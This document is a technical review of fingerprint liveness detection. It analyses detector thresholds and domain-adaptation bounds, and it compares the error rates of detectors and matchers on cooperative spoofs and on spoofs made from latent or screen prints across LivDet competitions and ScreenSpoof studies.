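A detector may have learned useful features and still fail because its threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose bona fide images score between 70 and 95 in the laboratory and cooperative spoofs score between 5 and 30. A threshold of 50 makes no errors. If non-cooperative spoofs then score between 55 and 65, the detector accepts all of them, even though a threshold of 67 would reject them all without rejecting any bona fide images.

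The equal error rate (EER), a common summary figure, does not show this failure. It is the error rate at the threshold where the detector's two error rates are equal. To compute it for the new spoofs, a tester uses the new data to choose a threshold in the gap between 65 and 70, and reports an EER of 0%, even though the deployed system has an APCER of 100% at its own threshold.

*When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) examines this problem in detectors of synthetic speech. Its proposed test, "threshold transfer", fixes the threshold on the original labelled data, then uses it on the new data to measure both error rates and their average. In the fingerprint example, the average would be 50%, no better than chance. The paper also proves that several common corrections, such as shifting or rescaling all the scores, leave the EER unchanged, because the EER depends only on the order of the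 scores and these corrections preserve it. Such a correction could therefore make a failing system work, or a working one fail, without changing its EER.

*A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports a related problem in iris recognition. When the images changed from near-infrared to visible light, several models had high error rates although they still kept bona fide samples and attacks in distinct regions of their feature space. This was partly because a threshold learned on near-infrared images did not suit the scores from visible light. The paper suggests remedies, including a separate threshold for each kind of light, but does not test them.

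Setting separate thresholds works less well for fabrication methods than for sensors. Operators can store a threshold for a system's sensor, but they cannot know how an attacker made the object on the glass, so they need one threshold for all methods. They can set it using bona fide images alone, for instance so that the detector rejects 1% of real users, and that BPCER should roughly hold as long as the users and the sensor stay the same. However, this does not limit the APCER on a new kind of spoof.

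Raising the threshold also doesn't help if spoofs score as high as many real fingers. In the invented example, a stricter setting stops the new spoofs without rejecting any more real users. If those spoofs had scored between 80 and 90, in the middle of the bona fide range, any threshold that stopped them would also have rejected many real fingers, and the operator would have needed a better detector.

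### What the theory of domain adaptation can promise

Domain adaptation is the study of what happens when a program learns from one kind of data, the source, and then has to work on another, the target. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, it is:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

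Here the source would be the laboratory collection and the target would be the presentations in deployment. The symbols stand for the following:

- **d** is the divergence between the two sets of inputs. To find it, take any two classifiers of the type under study and compare how often they disagree on source images with how often they disagree on target images. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair produces, so it ranges from 0 to 2.
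- **λ** is the combined error, source plus target, of the single classifier that does best on both together.

A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose the detector has a source error of 3% and the best joint classifier has an error of 1% on both source and target. The two can disagree on at most 4% of source images, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. If d is 0.8, their disagreement can be at most 40 percentage points higher on the target, or 44%. The joint classifier is wrong on another 1% there, so the detector's target error is at most 45%, which matches the formula's 3% + 40% + 2%.

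This bound is only an upper limit. The real error could be 3% or lower, since the difference between source and target may not affect the features the detector uses. The bound therefore doesn't imply that non-cooperative spoofs are harder to detect, but it does explain why a low laboratory error isn't enough by itself.

Researchers can estimate the divergence without labels by training another classifier to tell source images from target images. The more often this classifier is wrong, the smaller the divergence. If it is never wrong, d is 2 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the error rate. This could easily happen with neural networks, which are flexible enough to pick up small differences between two collections.

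The term λ is harder to deal with because finding it requires labelled target data, and *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that computing it is usually intractable anyway. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that people typically assume λ is small but should not ignore it, and that methods which change how a network represents its inputs also change λ. If λ is large, no classifier of that type does well on both source and target data, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on the source alone cannot be expected to give a good result.

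Making the two sets of images look alike does not guarantee success. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that a meaningful error bound has to cover differences in labelling as well as in the inputs. For example, the same kind of fingerprint image might always come from a live finger in the laboratory but often from a spoof in deployment, so the correct label would often differ.

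The bound is also a poor guide to security because it limits only the overall error. When attacks are rare, a detector could satisfy even a very tight bound and still have an APCER of 100%.

One way around this is to apply the same reasoning to spoofs alone, with cooperative spoofs as the source and non-cooperative spoofs as the target. Then λ is zero, provided that the classifiers considered include one that rejects everything, and the bound becomes:

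non-cooperative APCER ≤ cooperative APCER + ½ d

For the APCERs of 5% and 50% in the mixture example, the divergence d between the two kinds of spoof would have to be at least 0.9. But estimating d requires a sample of non-cooperative spoofs, and a laboratory that has such a sample can measure the APCER directly by presenting those spoofs to the detector and counting how many it accepts.

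## Experiments that compare cooperative and non-cooperative fingerprint spoofs

Only a few experiments have tested fingerprint detectors on both cooperative spoofs and spoofs made from latent prints, and their results conflict. In a 2012 study and in LivDet 2013, the latent-print spoofs were easier to detect. Marasco and colleagues then reported that existing detectors did worse on them. The two ScreenSpoof studies found large changes in both directions, depending on the detector and the sensor. Several of these papers call their latent-print spoofs non-cooperative, but nearly all the prints seem to have come from volunteers who left them for the study, which makes the spoofs semi-cooperative. The clear exception is a collection of 67 marks from phones in daily use.

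### A detector trained on both kinds

*A High Performance Fingerprint Liveness Detection Method Based on Quality Related Features* (Galbally, Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues, 2021 preprint of a 2012 paper) describes a detector that classifies fingerprints as real or fake by their image quality. It uses up to ten measures of ridge strength, continuity and clarity. For each sensor, the researchers tried all 1,023 combinations of these measures and used the best one in a linear classifier.

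For the comparison, they used three sensors (optical, capacitive and thermal) and one spoof material. Each sensor had 510 live and 510 spoof images, which they split in half. Each half contained 127 images of cooperative spoofs and 128 of spoofs from latent prints. They trained the detector on one half, tested it on the other, and then swapped the halves. The error in the table is the average of the share of spoofs accepted and the share of live fingers rejected.

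| Sensor | Average error with cooperative spoofs | Average error with latent-print spoofs |
|---|---|---|
| Optical | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Capacitive | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Thermal | 7.6% | 4.2% |

The latent-print spoofs were easier to detect on all three sensors. Galbally and colleagues had expected this, because making a spoof from a latent print takes more steps and each step adds flaws. They also plotted three of the quality measures, and on every sensor the latent-print spoofs lay further from live fingers than the cooperative spoofs did.

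This comparison controls for material and sensor, which are the same for both kinds of spoof. But the detector's training data included latent-print spoofs, so the result is weak evidence of how a detector would perform on them without such training. Performance also depends on the choice of features. Copying from a trace degrades image quality, so a detector based on image quality would probably do well on rough copies.

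The size of the gap is also less certain than its direction. On the capacitive sensor, the detector rejected about 7% of live fingers in the paper's overall results. That alone would make the average error at least 3.5%, yet the reported figure for latent-print spoofs is 2.7%. The thermal sensor's figures have the same problem. The tests of the two kinds of spoof may have used different live images or thresholds, or one of the tables may have two columns swapped.

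### LivDet 2013

The 2013 competition was much larger. *LivDet 2013 fingerprint liveness detection competition 2013* (Ghiani, Yambay and colleagues, 2013) reports eleven algorithms from nine participants. Two of the four datasets contained spoofs made from latent prints that volunteers had left on paper, and the other two cooperative spoofs. Each dataset had its own training images, so entrants could train on latent-print spoofs too. Casula and colleagues (2022) report that the winner averaged 95.9% accuracy on the latent-print data and 77.4% on the cooperative data.

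That gap of 18.5 percentage points may partly reflect differences between sensors, because no sensor in the competition recorded both kinds of spoof. Two optical sensors, from Biometrika and ItalData, recorded the latent-print spoofs. An optical sensor from CrossMatch and a thermal swipe sensor recorded the cooperative ones. Accuracy also includes results on live fingers, so unusual live images can lower it even if the spoofs are easy to detect.

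Ghiani and colleagues' 2016 review of the competition series reports that the algorithms had trouble recognising the live images in the CrossMatch dataset. Benchmark algorithms at the two organising universities did about as badly as the entrants, with an equal error rate of 41.28%. When the organisers redivided the volunteers between the training and test sets at random, 1,000 times, the equal error rate averaged 9.92%. Moving even one person was enough to bring the share of rejected live fingers down to 15% or below. The organisers concluded that the original division was an anomaly and dropped the dataset from their results.

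The winner's 77.4% appears to include the original CrossMatch data, since CrossMatch was one of only two cooperative datasets. The comparison is much weaker without it. In the 2016 review, the average error of all entrants on the remaining datasets was 7.32% and 12.25% for the two with latent-print spoofs, and 16.67% for the swipe sensor, the only cooperative dataset left. This reduces the gap to about 7 points. The swipe sensor also has a far lower resolution than the others, and the organisers found it difficult to record spoofs on it at all. The entrants' results varied widely, with standard deviations between 9 and 18 points.

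On the redivided CrossMatch data, the benchmark algorithms wrongly rejected 7.57% of live fingers and accepted 13.41% of the cooperative spoofs, an average error of 10.5%. The entrants' average error on the two latent-print datasets was 9.8%. The algorithms were different, so the similar averages don't prove that the two kinds of spoof are equally hard to detect, but they suggest that much of the original gap came from the sensors and an unlucky choice of people.

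### The same sensors two years earlier

The organisers had a better comparison available. In LivDet 2011, the Biometrika and ItalData sensors had recorded cooperative spoofs, and the materials were nearly the same as in 2013. The average error of the entrants was as follows:

| Year and type of spoof | Biometrika | ItalData | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, cooperative | 31.30% | 29.50% | 30.40% |
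| 2013, from latent prints | 7.32% | 12.25% | 9.78% |

Ghiani and colleagues attribute the fall to the cruder spoofs, but they warn that the algorithms had also changed and that independent experiments were needed. *LivDet 2011* (2012) lists only three entrants for the algorithms part, so the 2011 figures are averages over three programs.

Detectors were improving quickly at the time. Across all the datasets in the 2016 review, the average error on cooperative spoofs fell from about 25% in 2011 to about 14% in 2015, even though the 2015 test included some materials that entrants had not trained on. Better algorithms could therefore have caused much of the 20-point fall between 2011 and 2013. They probably did not cause all of it, because the average error on cooperative spoofs in 2015 was still higher than the 9.78% on latent-print spoofs in 2013.

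In their later review, Micheletto and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the APCER, which live images do not affect. They concluded that latent prints copied in the traditional way were "far from being a real threat" to detectors. Ghiani and colleagues had cautioned that an average error of 10% on a realistic attack should not be underestimated.

### A reported drop in performance

Marasco and colleagues seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They reported that existing detectors performed worse on non-cooperative attacks, and questioned the common belief that such spoofs are of lower quality. Yet in 2020 Casula and colleagues described this work as an analysis of the LivDet 2013 spoofs and said that the spoofs' effectiveness was "quite limited".

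The two descriptions are compatible, because a detector that accepts 2% of cooperative spoofs and 8% of latent-print spoofs has four times the error rate on the latter but still stops most attacks. Marasco and colleagues note that the lowest error rates on latent-print spoofs at the time came from neural networks trained on cooperative spoofs, although these networks needed too much computing power to run easily on phones.

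Training may also explain why Marasco and colleagues saw a drop when there was an improvement in the LivDet 2013 competition. Entrants could train their detectors on latent-print spoofs before the test, while Marasco and colleagues were concerned with detectors trained only on cooperative spoofs.

### Clean prints on a phone screen

In the 2020 ScreenSpoof study, Casula and colleagues tested the three winning algorithms from LivDet 2019. One of them, PADUnkFv, uses hand-designed features, while ZJUT and JLW are neural networks. All three were trained only on cooperative spoofs. The test spoofs came from prints that 30 volunteers had placed on a clean phone screen, and the researchers recorded these spoofs on two optical sensors, from Green Bit and DigitalPersona. They chose clean, complete prints to represent an attacker who had found the best possible trace.

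The cooperative side of the comparison uses the LivDet 2019 test set, which *LivDet in Action* (Orrù, Casula and colleagues, 2019) describes. The table gives the APCER at two thresholds. The first pair of columns uses the competition's fixed threshold of 50. The second pair uses the threshold at which the detector rejects exactly 1% of the live fingers in that test set.

| Sensor and detector | Cooperative, threshold 50 | Semi-cooperative, threshold 50 | Cooperative, 1% BPCER | Semi-cooperative, 1% BPCER |
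|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Bit, PADUnkFv | 1.55% | 32.83% | 14.22% | 48.39% |
| Green Bit, ZJUT | 1.14% | 0.61% | 0.16% | 0.17% |
| Green Bit, JLW | 1.14% | 0.72% | 0.33% | 0.17% |
| DigitalPersona, PADUnkFv | 7.67% | 15.06% | 40.95% | 20.61% |
| DigitalPersona, ZJUT | 14.15% | 19.67% | 55.68% | 27.56% |
| DigitalPersona, JLW | 14.06% | 19.67% | 55.60% | 27.67% |

Casula and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of spoof posed a threat "of the same level". That is a fair overall impression, but it leaves out a twentyfold increase for PADUnkFv on the Green Bit sensor.

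On the DigitalPersona sensor, all three detectors accepted more semi-cooperative than cooperative spoofs at a threshold of 50. At a BPCER of 1%, however, they accepted about twice as many cooperative spoofs as semi-cooperative ones. The live images are probably the reason. At a threshold of 50, ZJUT wrongly rejected 7.75% of the live fingers in the LivDet set. Reducing that to 1% requires a much lower threshold, which lets in more spoofs of any kind. The ScreenSpoof set has its own live images, which were apparently easier to recognise, so its threshold could stay higher. A comparison at 1% BPCER is therefore partly a comparison of two groups of live fingers. The columns for a threshold of 50 better show how a detector responds to the two kinds of spoof with its threshold unchanged.

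Both test sets contain two mixtures labelled Mix 1 and Mix 2, but the third material is Body Double in the ScreenSpoof set and Liquid Ecoflex in the LivDet set. This difference can't explain the result for PADUnkFv, because its training data for the Green Bit sensor included Body Double and it still accepted 37.67% of the semi-cooperative spoofs made from that material.

The problem of the third material disappears if we calculate the highest possible error rate for any one material. On the Green Bit sensor, PADUnkFv accepted 19 (1.55%) of 1,224 cooperative spoof images, which included 408 of each material. Even if all 19 were from the same material, the APCER for that material would be only 4.7%. For semi-cooperative spoofs in Mix 1 and Mix 2, it was 29.00% and 31.83%. So with the same sensor, threshold and material, the detector accepted semi-cooperative spoofs at least six times as often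 as cooperative ones. This is a clear exception to the argument that cooperative spoofs set an upper limit on a detector's errors, although the two sets of spoofs may have come from different fingerprint donors and makers.

ZJUT and JLW have almost identical error rates throughout, as they did in the competition. They may share much of their design, in which case their similar results are not independent evidence.

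### Marks from phones in daily use

In 2022, Casula and colleagues replaced the clean, requested prints with marks that people had left on their own phones in ordinary use. The marks yielded 2,010 spoof images per sensor. They kept the same three detectors, two sensors and three materials, so the main difference was the trace. The table gives the APCER at a threshold of 50.

| Sensor and detector | Requested prints | Everyday marks |
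|---|---|---|
| Green Bit, PADUnkFv | 32.83% | 1.04% |
| Green Bit, ZJUT | 0.61% | 9.35% |
| Green Bit, JLW | 0.72% | 9.45% |
| DigitalPersona, PADUnkFv | 15.06% | 0.05% |
| DigitalPersona, ZJUT | 19.67% | 0.00% |
| DigitalPersona, JLW | 19.67% | 0.00% |

On the DigitalPersona sensor, where the background noise from the phone screens was more visible, the detectors caught nearly all the spoofs. On the Green Bit sensor, PADUnkFv went from accepting a third of the spoofs to accepting one in a hundred, while the two networks made more errors. Their errors also rose at a BPCER of 1%, but less steeply, from 0.17% to about 3%.

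The everyday marks were easier for PADUnkFv to distinguish from live fingers. Its improvement was just as large at a BPCER of 1%, where its APCER fell from 48.39% to 3.03%, as at the liveness threshold of 50. A small shift in scores could have caused the improvement at that threshold, because PADUnkFv's scores tend to lie close to 50, whereas the networks push most images towards 0 or 100.

Nearly all of the networks' extra errors involved one material. ZJUT wrongly accepted 188 of the 2,010 images, and about 175 of those were in Mix 2, which gives an APCER of 26.12% for that material and about 1% for each of the other two. JLW's figure for Mix 2 is 26.27%. (One table in the paper has 16.27%, but the detector's overall average only works out with the higher number.)

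The calculation used for PADUnkFv also applies here. In LivDet 2019, the networks accepted 14 of the 1,224 cooperative spoof images on the Green Bit sensor. Even if all 14 were in Mix 2, the APCER for cooperative spoofs in that material would be 3.4%, compared with 26% for spoofs made from everyday marks. If the mixture was the same in both years, this is the most direct evidence so far that a detector can do worse on truly non-cooperative spoofs than on cooperative ones. However, it involves only one sensor, one material and two similar networks. In the other four pairings of detector and sensor, the detector accepted fewer of the everyday spoofs than of the cooperative ones, so the usual belief that non-cooperative spoofs are easier to detect tends to hold, but not always.

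On the Green Bit sensor, ZJUT accepted 15.45% of spoofs made from partial marks, compared with 8.15% of those made from complete marks. There were only 11 partial marks, too few to establish a pattern, but the missing part of a print was evidently not enough by itself for ZJUT to detect the spoof.

### What the networks relied on

To check whether the spoofs that fooled the networks were simply good copies, Casula and colleagues graded all the images with NFIQ, a program from the US standards institute NIST that rates fingerprint images from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). They then compared the grades with the detectors' liveness scores.

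On the Green Bit sensor, image quality explained very little of the difference in liveness scores. Cooperative spoofs had about the same NFIQ quality as live fingers, but the networks gave most of them low liveness scores. Non-cooperative spoofs had poor NFIQ quality, but the liveness scores for those in Mix 2 were spread across the whole scale. On the DigitalPersona sensor, quality and liveness scores were related. Many of the good-quality spoofs had liveness scores above 50, and the poor-quality ones had low scores.

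The researchers next compared pixel brightness. On the DigitalPersona sensor, live fingers and all the spoofs had very similar average brightness profiles. On the Green Bit sensor, the profile for everyday marks in Mix 2 differed from the others. These images had fewer pure white pixels and more off-white ones than images from the requested prints, probably because of dirt on the screens.

To test whether this correlation was causal, they turned a random share of the off-white pixels pure white and reran the detectors. They repeated the test with changes only inside the print and with changes only outside it. The table gives the APCER for everyday marks in Mix 2, averaged over ten runs.

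| Images | ZJUT | JLW | PADUnkFv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26.12% | 26.27% | 0.90% |
| Pixels changed anywhere | 18.75% | 19.13% | 0.96% |
| Changed inside the print | 18.82% | 19.15% | 0.90% |
| Changed outside the print | 23.99% | 24.60% | 0.81% |

The same changes to live images had little effect, and the networks' BPCER stayed below 0.2%. The changes had therefore not made the networks more likely to classify every image as a spoof. Unlike the hand-designed detector, the networks relied at least partly on the brightness of pixels inside the print to identify live fingers.

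It is less clear how much of the failure this explains. The changes removed a little over a quarter of the networks' wrong acceptances. Casula and colleagues altered only a limited share of the pixels to keep the images from looking obviously edited, and a more thorough change might have removed more. The networks may also have relied on other features that nobody tested.

Dirt can't be the whole explanation, because the networks rejected about 99% of the Body Double and Mix 1 spoofs, which came from the same dirty marks. The combination of trace, material and sensor must have mattered. A laboratory that tested everyday marks with only Body Double or only Mix 1 would have missed the problem.

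### Adding semi-cooperative spoofs to the training data

If detectors fail on latent-print spoofs because their training data contained none, adding some should help. Casula and colleagues tried this with a simple five-layer neural network. They trained one version on cooperative spoofs alone and another on the same data plus the spoofs from requested prints, then tested both on the everyday marks.

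| Sensor | APCER after cooperative training | APCER with semi-cooperative spoofs added |
|---|---|---|
| Green Bit | 30.26% | 1.65% |
| DigitalPersona | 32.58% | 12.74% |

They concluded that spoofs made from requested prints are representative of those made from everyday marks, and that a designer can prepare for spoofs from everyday marks by collecting spoofs from requested prints. This would be very useful if true, since asking volunteers to touch a clean screen is much easier than searching borrowed phones for usable marks.

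The added spoofs and the test spoofs were made by the same method and from the same three materials. The paper does not identify the cooperative training data. If it was the LivDet 2019 training set, which the three winning detectors used, it contained no Mix 1 or Mix 2 spoofs for either sensor, and Body Double spoofs only for Green Bit. In that case, the added spoofs introduced two new materials for Green Bit and three for the other sensor, as well as a new fabrication method, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the materials from that of the method.

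The new materials may not explain all of the improvement. The Green Bit network improved more than the DigitalPersona network, even though the added spoofs would have given it only two new materials to learn from, compared with three for DigitalPersona. This is weak evidence, because the sensors differ in many other ways. Training a third version of the network on cooperative spoofs in the same three materials would have settled the question. If that version had done as well as the one trained with semi-cooperative spoofs, the gain would have come from the materials.

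The comparison also lacks a BPCER. Adding 1,800 spoof images per sensor could make a network more likely to classify any image as a spoof, which would lower the APCER but reject more real users. The researchers may well have checked for this, but readers can't rule it out from the published figures.

The detector was also simple and weak to begin with. After cooperative training, it accepted about a third of the everyday spoofs on the DigitalPersona sensor, and it still accepted 12.74% with the extra data. The three LivDet winners accepted practically none on that sensor, even though their training included no latent-print spoofs. These experiments did not test whether the extra data would help a strong detector. The Green Bit networks, which had a 9% error, would be the obvious candidates for that test.

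### Whether the spoofs would also match

Copies from latent prints might also fail at the matching stage. Goicoechea-Telleria, Fernandez-Saavedra and colleagues (2016), in *An Evaluation of Presentation Attack Detection of Fingerprint Biometric Systems Applying ISO/IEC*, tested the two kinds of spoof separately in a study of six people. They had no access to a detector, so they counted how many presentations produced a usable image that matched. The rates on one thermal and two capacitive sensors were 6%, 1% and 1% for cooperative spoofs and 1%, 0% and 0% for latent-print spoofs. Most latent-print spoofs failed before comparison because the sensor did not respond or the image was too poor.

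With so few people, these rates are only a rough guide, and later studies were less reassuring. Casula and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which 9% of 17,100 attacks with copies of prints from phone screens succeeded against five smartphones. In their own 2020 study, they measured the IAPMR, the share of spoofs that the detector and matcher together accepted, for the two networks:

| Sensor and system | Cooperative spoofs | Spoofs from requested prints |
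|---|---|---|
| Green Bit, ZJUT | 2.60% | 1.33% |
| Green Bit, JLW | 2.65% | 1.44% |
| DigitalPersona, ZJUT | 8.79% | 22.87% |
| DigitalPersona, JLW | 8.73% | 14.20% |

On the DigitalPersona sensor, the semi-cooperative spoofs kept enough of the ridge pattern to match. This fits what the researchers saw under the microscope, where even pores were visible on some of the spoofs. A clean print on glass loses much less detail than a print on paper did in 2013.

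Nobody has published the corresponding figures for everyday marks. In the 2022 study, Casula and colleagues ran the matching test only on spoofs from requested prints, which they considered the more serious threat. If a spoof must pass the detector before it reaches the matcher, the 9.35% for ZJUT on the Green Bit sensor is an upper limit on the share that pass both. The real share could be much lower, particularly for partial marks.

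### Why the studies disagree

Differences in training data explain part of the disagreement. Galbally and colleagues and the LivDet 2013 entrants had latent-print spoofs in their training data and found them easier to detect than cooperative ones. The three LivDet 2019 winners had none, and some of them did far worse on latent-print spoofs than on cooperative ones. But the winners also rejected nearly all the everyday spoofs on the DigitalPersona sensor without having trained on any, so a detector doesn't always need examples. The retraining test is the only experiment here that deliberately changed the training data, and it probably changed the materials too.

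The quality of the trace seems to matter at least as much. The 2013 spoofs were made from processed prints on paper that had lost much of their detail, the 2020 spoofs from sharp photographs of clean prints, and the 2022 spoofs from smudged marks, yet all three are called latent-print spoofs. On the DigitalPersona sensor, moving from clean prints to smudged marks cut the APCER from between 15% and 20% to almost zero, with the same detectors and materials. Results for one kind of latent print therefore don't reliably predict results for another. Nor is the dirtiest trace always the safest for the defender, as the networks' results on the Green Bit sensor show.

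The results also depend on the detector. On the Green Bit sensor, clean prints were a serious threat to PADUnkFv and everyday marks were not, while ZJUT showed the reverse on the same images. The ScreenSpoof results come from only three detectors, two of them nearly identical, which is too few to say which pattern is typical. LivDet 2021 later tested 23 algorithms on spoofs made from requested prints.

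## Competition results on spoofs made by an unfamiliar method

The LivDet organisers have tested detectors on both cooperative and ScreenSpoof spoofs in the 2021, 2023 and 2025 editions. In 2021 and 2025, most entries accepted far more of the ScreenSpoof spoofs than of the cooperative ones. The 2023 results were mixed, and on one scanner about half of the entries detected the ScreenSpoof spoofs better.

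### How LivDet 2021 separated method from material

For each of two optical scanners, from Green Bit and Dermalog, entrants received 1,250 live images and 1,500 images of cooperative spoofs, which came from 25 people and were made of two materials. The test set came from 41 other people and used neither material. For each scanner, it contained 2,460 images of cooperative spoofs and 2,460 of ScreenSpoof spoofs. Both methods used the same materials. For each method, the Green Bit set had 820 images of each of three materials, and the Dermalog set had 1,230 images of each of two.

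The 2021 comparison isolates the fabrication method better than most earlier ones because the scanner, materials, detector and threshold were the same for both kinds of spoof. In LivDet 2013, different sensors recorded the two kinds, and the 2020 ScreenSpoof study used a different third material for each. Every test material in 2021 was new to anyone who used only the official training data, so any difficulty with new materials affected both halves of the test.

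The comparison still covers every step from finger to spoof, including the image processing, so it can't show which step caused a difference. The organisers also don't say whether the same staff made both kinds of spoof.

The ScreenSpoof spoofs in this test were most likely semi-cooperative, although *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* describes the prints as left during regular phone use. In their 2022 follow-up, Casula and colleagues classify the competition's data as "in vitro", meaning the prints were requested. They are probably right, since several people worked on both papers and the organisers had to know which enrolled finger each spoof copied.

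### Error rates in 2021

Ten algorithms entered Challenge 1, which tested a detector and matcher together, and 13 entered Challenge 2, which tested detectors alone. The table gives the Challenge 2 results at the fixed threshold of 50.

| Entry | Green Bit BPCER | Green Bit APCER, cooperative | Green Bit APCER, ScreenSpoof | Dermalog BPCER | Dermalog APCER, cooperative | Dermalog APCER, ScreenSpoof |
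|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| megvii_ensemble | 0.05% | 2.72% | 13.62% | 0.24% | 0.04% | 28.66% |
| megvii_single | 0.29% | 6.30% | 13.94% | 0.83% | 0.77% | 29.07% |
| LivDetDobC2 | 0.59% | 25.41% | 3.25% | 1.07% | 0.28% | 31.34% |
| LivDetColC2 | 0.20% | 29.88% | 24.76% | 1.61% | 0.16% | 58.86% |
| PADUnk | 1.46% | 37.20% | 18.42% | 2.68% | 4.80% | 24.72% |
| LiveID | 15.76% | 40.98% | 11.63% | 15.27% | 26.71% | 33.66% |
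| contreras | 8.98% | 3.94% | 26.67% | 5.27% | 7.60% | 73.94% |
| B_d2 | 3.61% | 5.37% | 27.56% | 2.59% | 8.33% | 77.97% |
| bb8 | 3.46% | 7.85% | 39.80% | 2.39% | 4.27% | 69.51% |
| r2d2 | 2.20% | 12.36% | 57.93% | 1.27% | 2.56% | 82.11% |
| JLWLivDetL | 2.59% | 8.21% | 54.11% | 0.68% | 2.80% | 95.12% |
| hda | 4.10% | 24.11% | 81.71% | 7.95% | 13.13% | 58.46% |
| TYSYFingerNet | 13.12% | 54.19% | 58.38% | 2.10% | 30.65% | 79.31% |

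The most accurate entry overall was megvii_ensemble, from the Beijing company Megvii. On the Dermalog scanner, it accepted one of the 2,460 cooperative spoof images and 705 of the 2,460 ScreenSpoof images. On Green Bit, it accepted 67 cooperative spoof images and 335 ScreenSpoof images.

On the Dermalog scanner, all 13 entries did worse on ScreenSpoof spoofs than on cooperative ones, and the average APCER rose from 7.9% to 57.1%. On the Green Bit scanner, nine did worse and the average rose from 19.9% to 33.2%. The detectors' error rates on cooperative spoofs were therefore not an upper limit, even for spoofs made of the same materials.

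Unfamiliarity with the method may not alone cause error rates this high. In the 2020 study, the 2019 winner JLW accepted only 0.72% of spoofs made from requested prints on the same model of Green Bit scanner. JLWLivDetL, a 2021 entry from the same company, accepted 54.11%. Two of the three materials, Mix 1 and Body Double, were in both tests. Even if JLWLivDetL accepted every spoof in the third material, it would still have accepted at least 31% of those in the other two. The company declared no training on ScreenSpoof spoofs for either version. But the algorithm had changed, and the 2021 training set, unlike the 2019 one, contained no glue-like material.

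The cooperative half of the 2021 test was also hard. In their review of the series, Micheletto and colleagues report that the average APCER of the three best algorithms rose from 4.75% in 2019 to 27.02% in 2021. The average was 17.13% on the 2021 cooperative data alone, so the new fabrication method explains only part of the increase.

The organisers concluded that hand-designed detectors generalised better than neural networks, particularly on the Dermalog ScreenSpoof data. This conclusion seems to depend on one hand-designed detector, PADUnk, which had the lowest APCER on that data. Another, contreras, accepted 73.94% of the spoofs, and the only hand-designed entry in Challenge 1 accepted 65.28%.

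### Entries that did better on ScreenSpoof

Four of the 13 entries accepted fewer ScreenSpoof spoofs than cooperative ones on Green Bit. LivDetDobC2 had the largest relative drop, from 25.41% of cooperative spoofs to 3.25% of ScreenSpoof ones.

Dermalog, which makes the other scanner, submitted both LivDetDobC2 and LivDetColC2 and trained them on additional data that the organisers don't list. The ScreenSpoof collection from 2020 covered the Green Bit scanner but not Dermalog's, so a company that had somehow trained on it might well do better on Green Bit alone. This is speculation, and it can't explain the other two improvements, by LiveID and PADUnk, which declared no additional data.

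LiveID rejected about one in six live fingers, so it is a weaker example of good detection. PADUnk is more useful because its BPCER was only 1.46%. It appears to be related to PADUnkFv, the hand-designed 2019 winner. The 2020 study found a large change in the opposite direction for PADUnkFv on the same scanner model. Even within one family of detectors, which kind of spoof is harder to detect can change from one test to the next.

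All four entries had a high APCER on the cooperative Green Bit spoofs, between 25% and 41%. All six entries with a cooperative APCER below 10% did worse on ScreenSpoof.

### New classifiers on the same features

The organisers also ran an experiment that helps explain the failures. Each Challenge 2 entry had to supply its feature vectors, the lists of numbers it uses to represent images. For each scanner and fabrication method, the organisers trained a new linear classifier on the vectors from 11 randomly chosen test volunteers, including their spoofs, and tested it on the other 30. They repeated the training and testing ten times with different random choices of volunteers.

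On the Dermalog ScreenSpoof data, accuracy changed as follows:

| Entry | Accuracy as submitted | Accuracy with the new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| JLWLivDetL | 45.41% | 96.93% |
| contreras | 57.27% | 99.41% |
| megvii_ensemble | 84.26% | 98.27% |

The features evidently still contained enough information to separate ScreenSpoof spoofs from live fingers. The original decision rules were fitted to separate live fingers from cooperative spoofs, and the resulting boundary was in the wrong place for ScreenSpoof spoofs.

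But the new classifiers had an advantage because they trained on the test materials as well as the new method. In a second experiment, the organisers partly addressed this by training on ScreenSpoof spoofs in one material and testing on those in the others. On Dermalog, nine of the 13 entries averaged over 98% accuracy, which suggests that examples of the method in one material help a detector with another. However, the same volunteers appeared in training and testing, which makes the task easier, and both Dermalog materials were silicones. On Green Bit, average accuracy was lower and more varied, from 54% to 97%.

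### Whether the spoofs also matched

Challenge 1 also measured the IAPMR of each complete system. Several of the ten systems are of little use for studying matching, because they rejected about half or more of genuine users on at least one scanner or accepted nearly every impostor with a live finger. The table shows three that worked reasonably well. The first two came from Dermalog, and the third, ALD_C, came from the University of Naples Federico II team, which won the challenge according to the University of Cagliari's *livdet 2021 results*.

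| Scanner and system | APCER, cooperative | APCER, ScreenSpoof | IAPMR, cooperative | IAPMR, ScreenSpoof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Bit, LivDet21DanC1 | 25.42% | 3.28% | 11.13% | 1.89% |
| Green Bit, LivDet21CanC1 | 29.98% | 25.00% | 12.89% | 15.52% |
| Green Bit, ALD_C | 31.82% | 83.28% | 1.50% | 20.39% |
| Dermalog, LivDet21DanC1 | 0.28% | 31.60% | 0.17% | 23.56% |
| Dermalog, LivDet21CanC1 | 0.18% | 59.06% | 0.09% | 33.79% |
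| Dermalog, ALD_C | 4.74% | 60.09% | 2.10% | 21.15% |

Matching stopped many of the ScreenSpoof spoofs, but on the Dermalog scanner the complete systems still accepted between 21% and 34% of them, compared with about 2% or less of cooperative spoofs. LivDet21CanC1's results on the Green Bit scanner show why acceptance rates are necessary for both the detector and the whole system. Its detector accepted fewer ScreenSpoof spoofs than cooperative ones, but the whole system accepted more.

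Dividing the IAPMR by the APCER roughly estimates the share of spoofs that fooled the whole system among those that fooled the detector. For LivDet21DanC1 on Dermalog, the ratio was about 75% for ScreenSpoof spoofs. For ALD_C on Green Bit, it was about 24% for ScreenSpoof spoofs and 5% for cooperative ones. The ratios also depend on how each system combines its liveness and match scores, so they aren't pure match rates. Still, they are evidence against expecting copies made from traces to usually fail to match, at least when the trace is a clean print.

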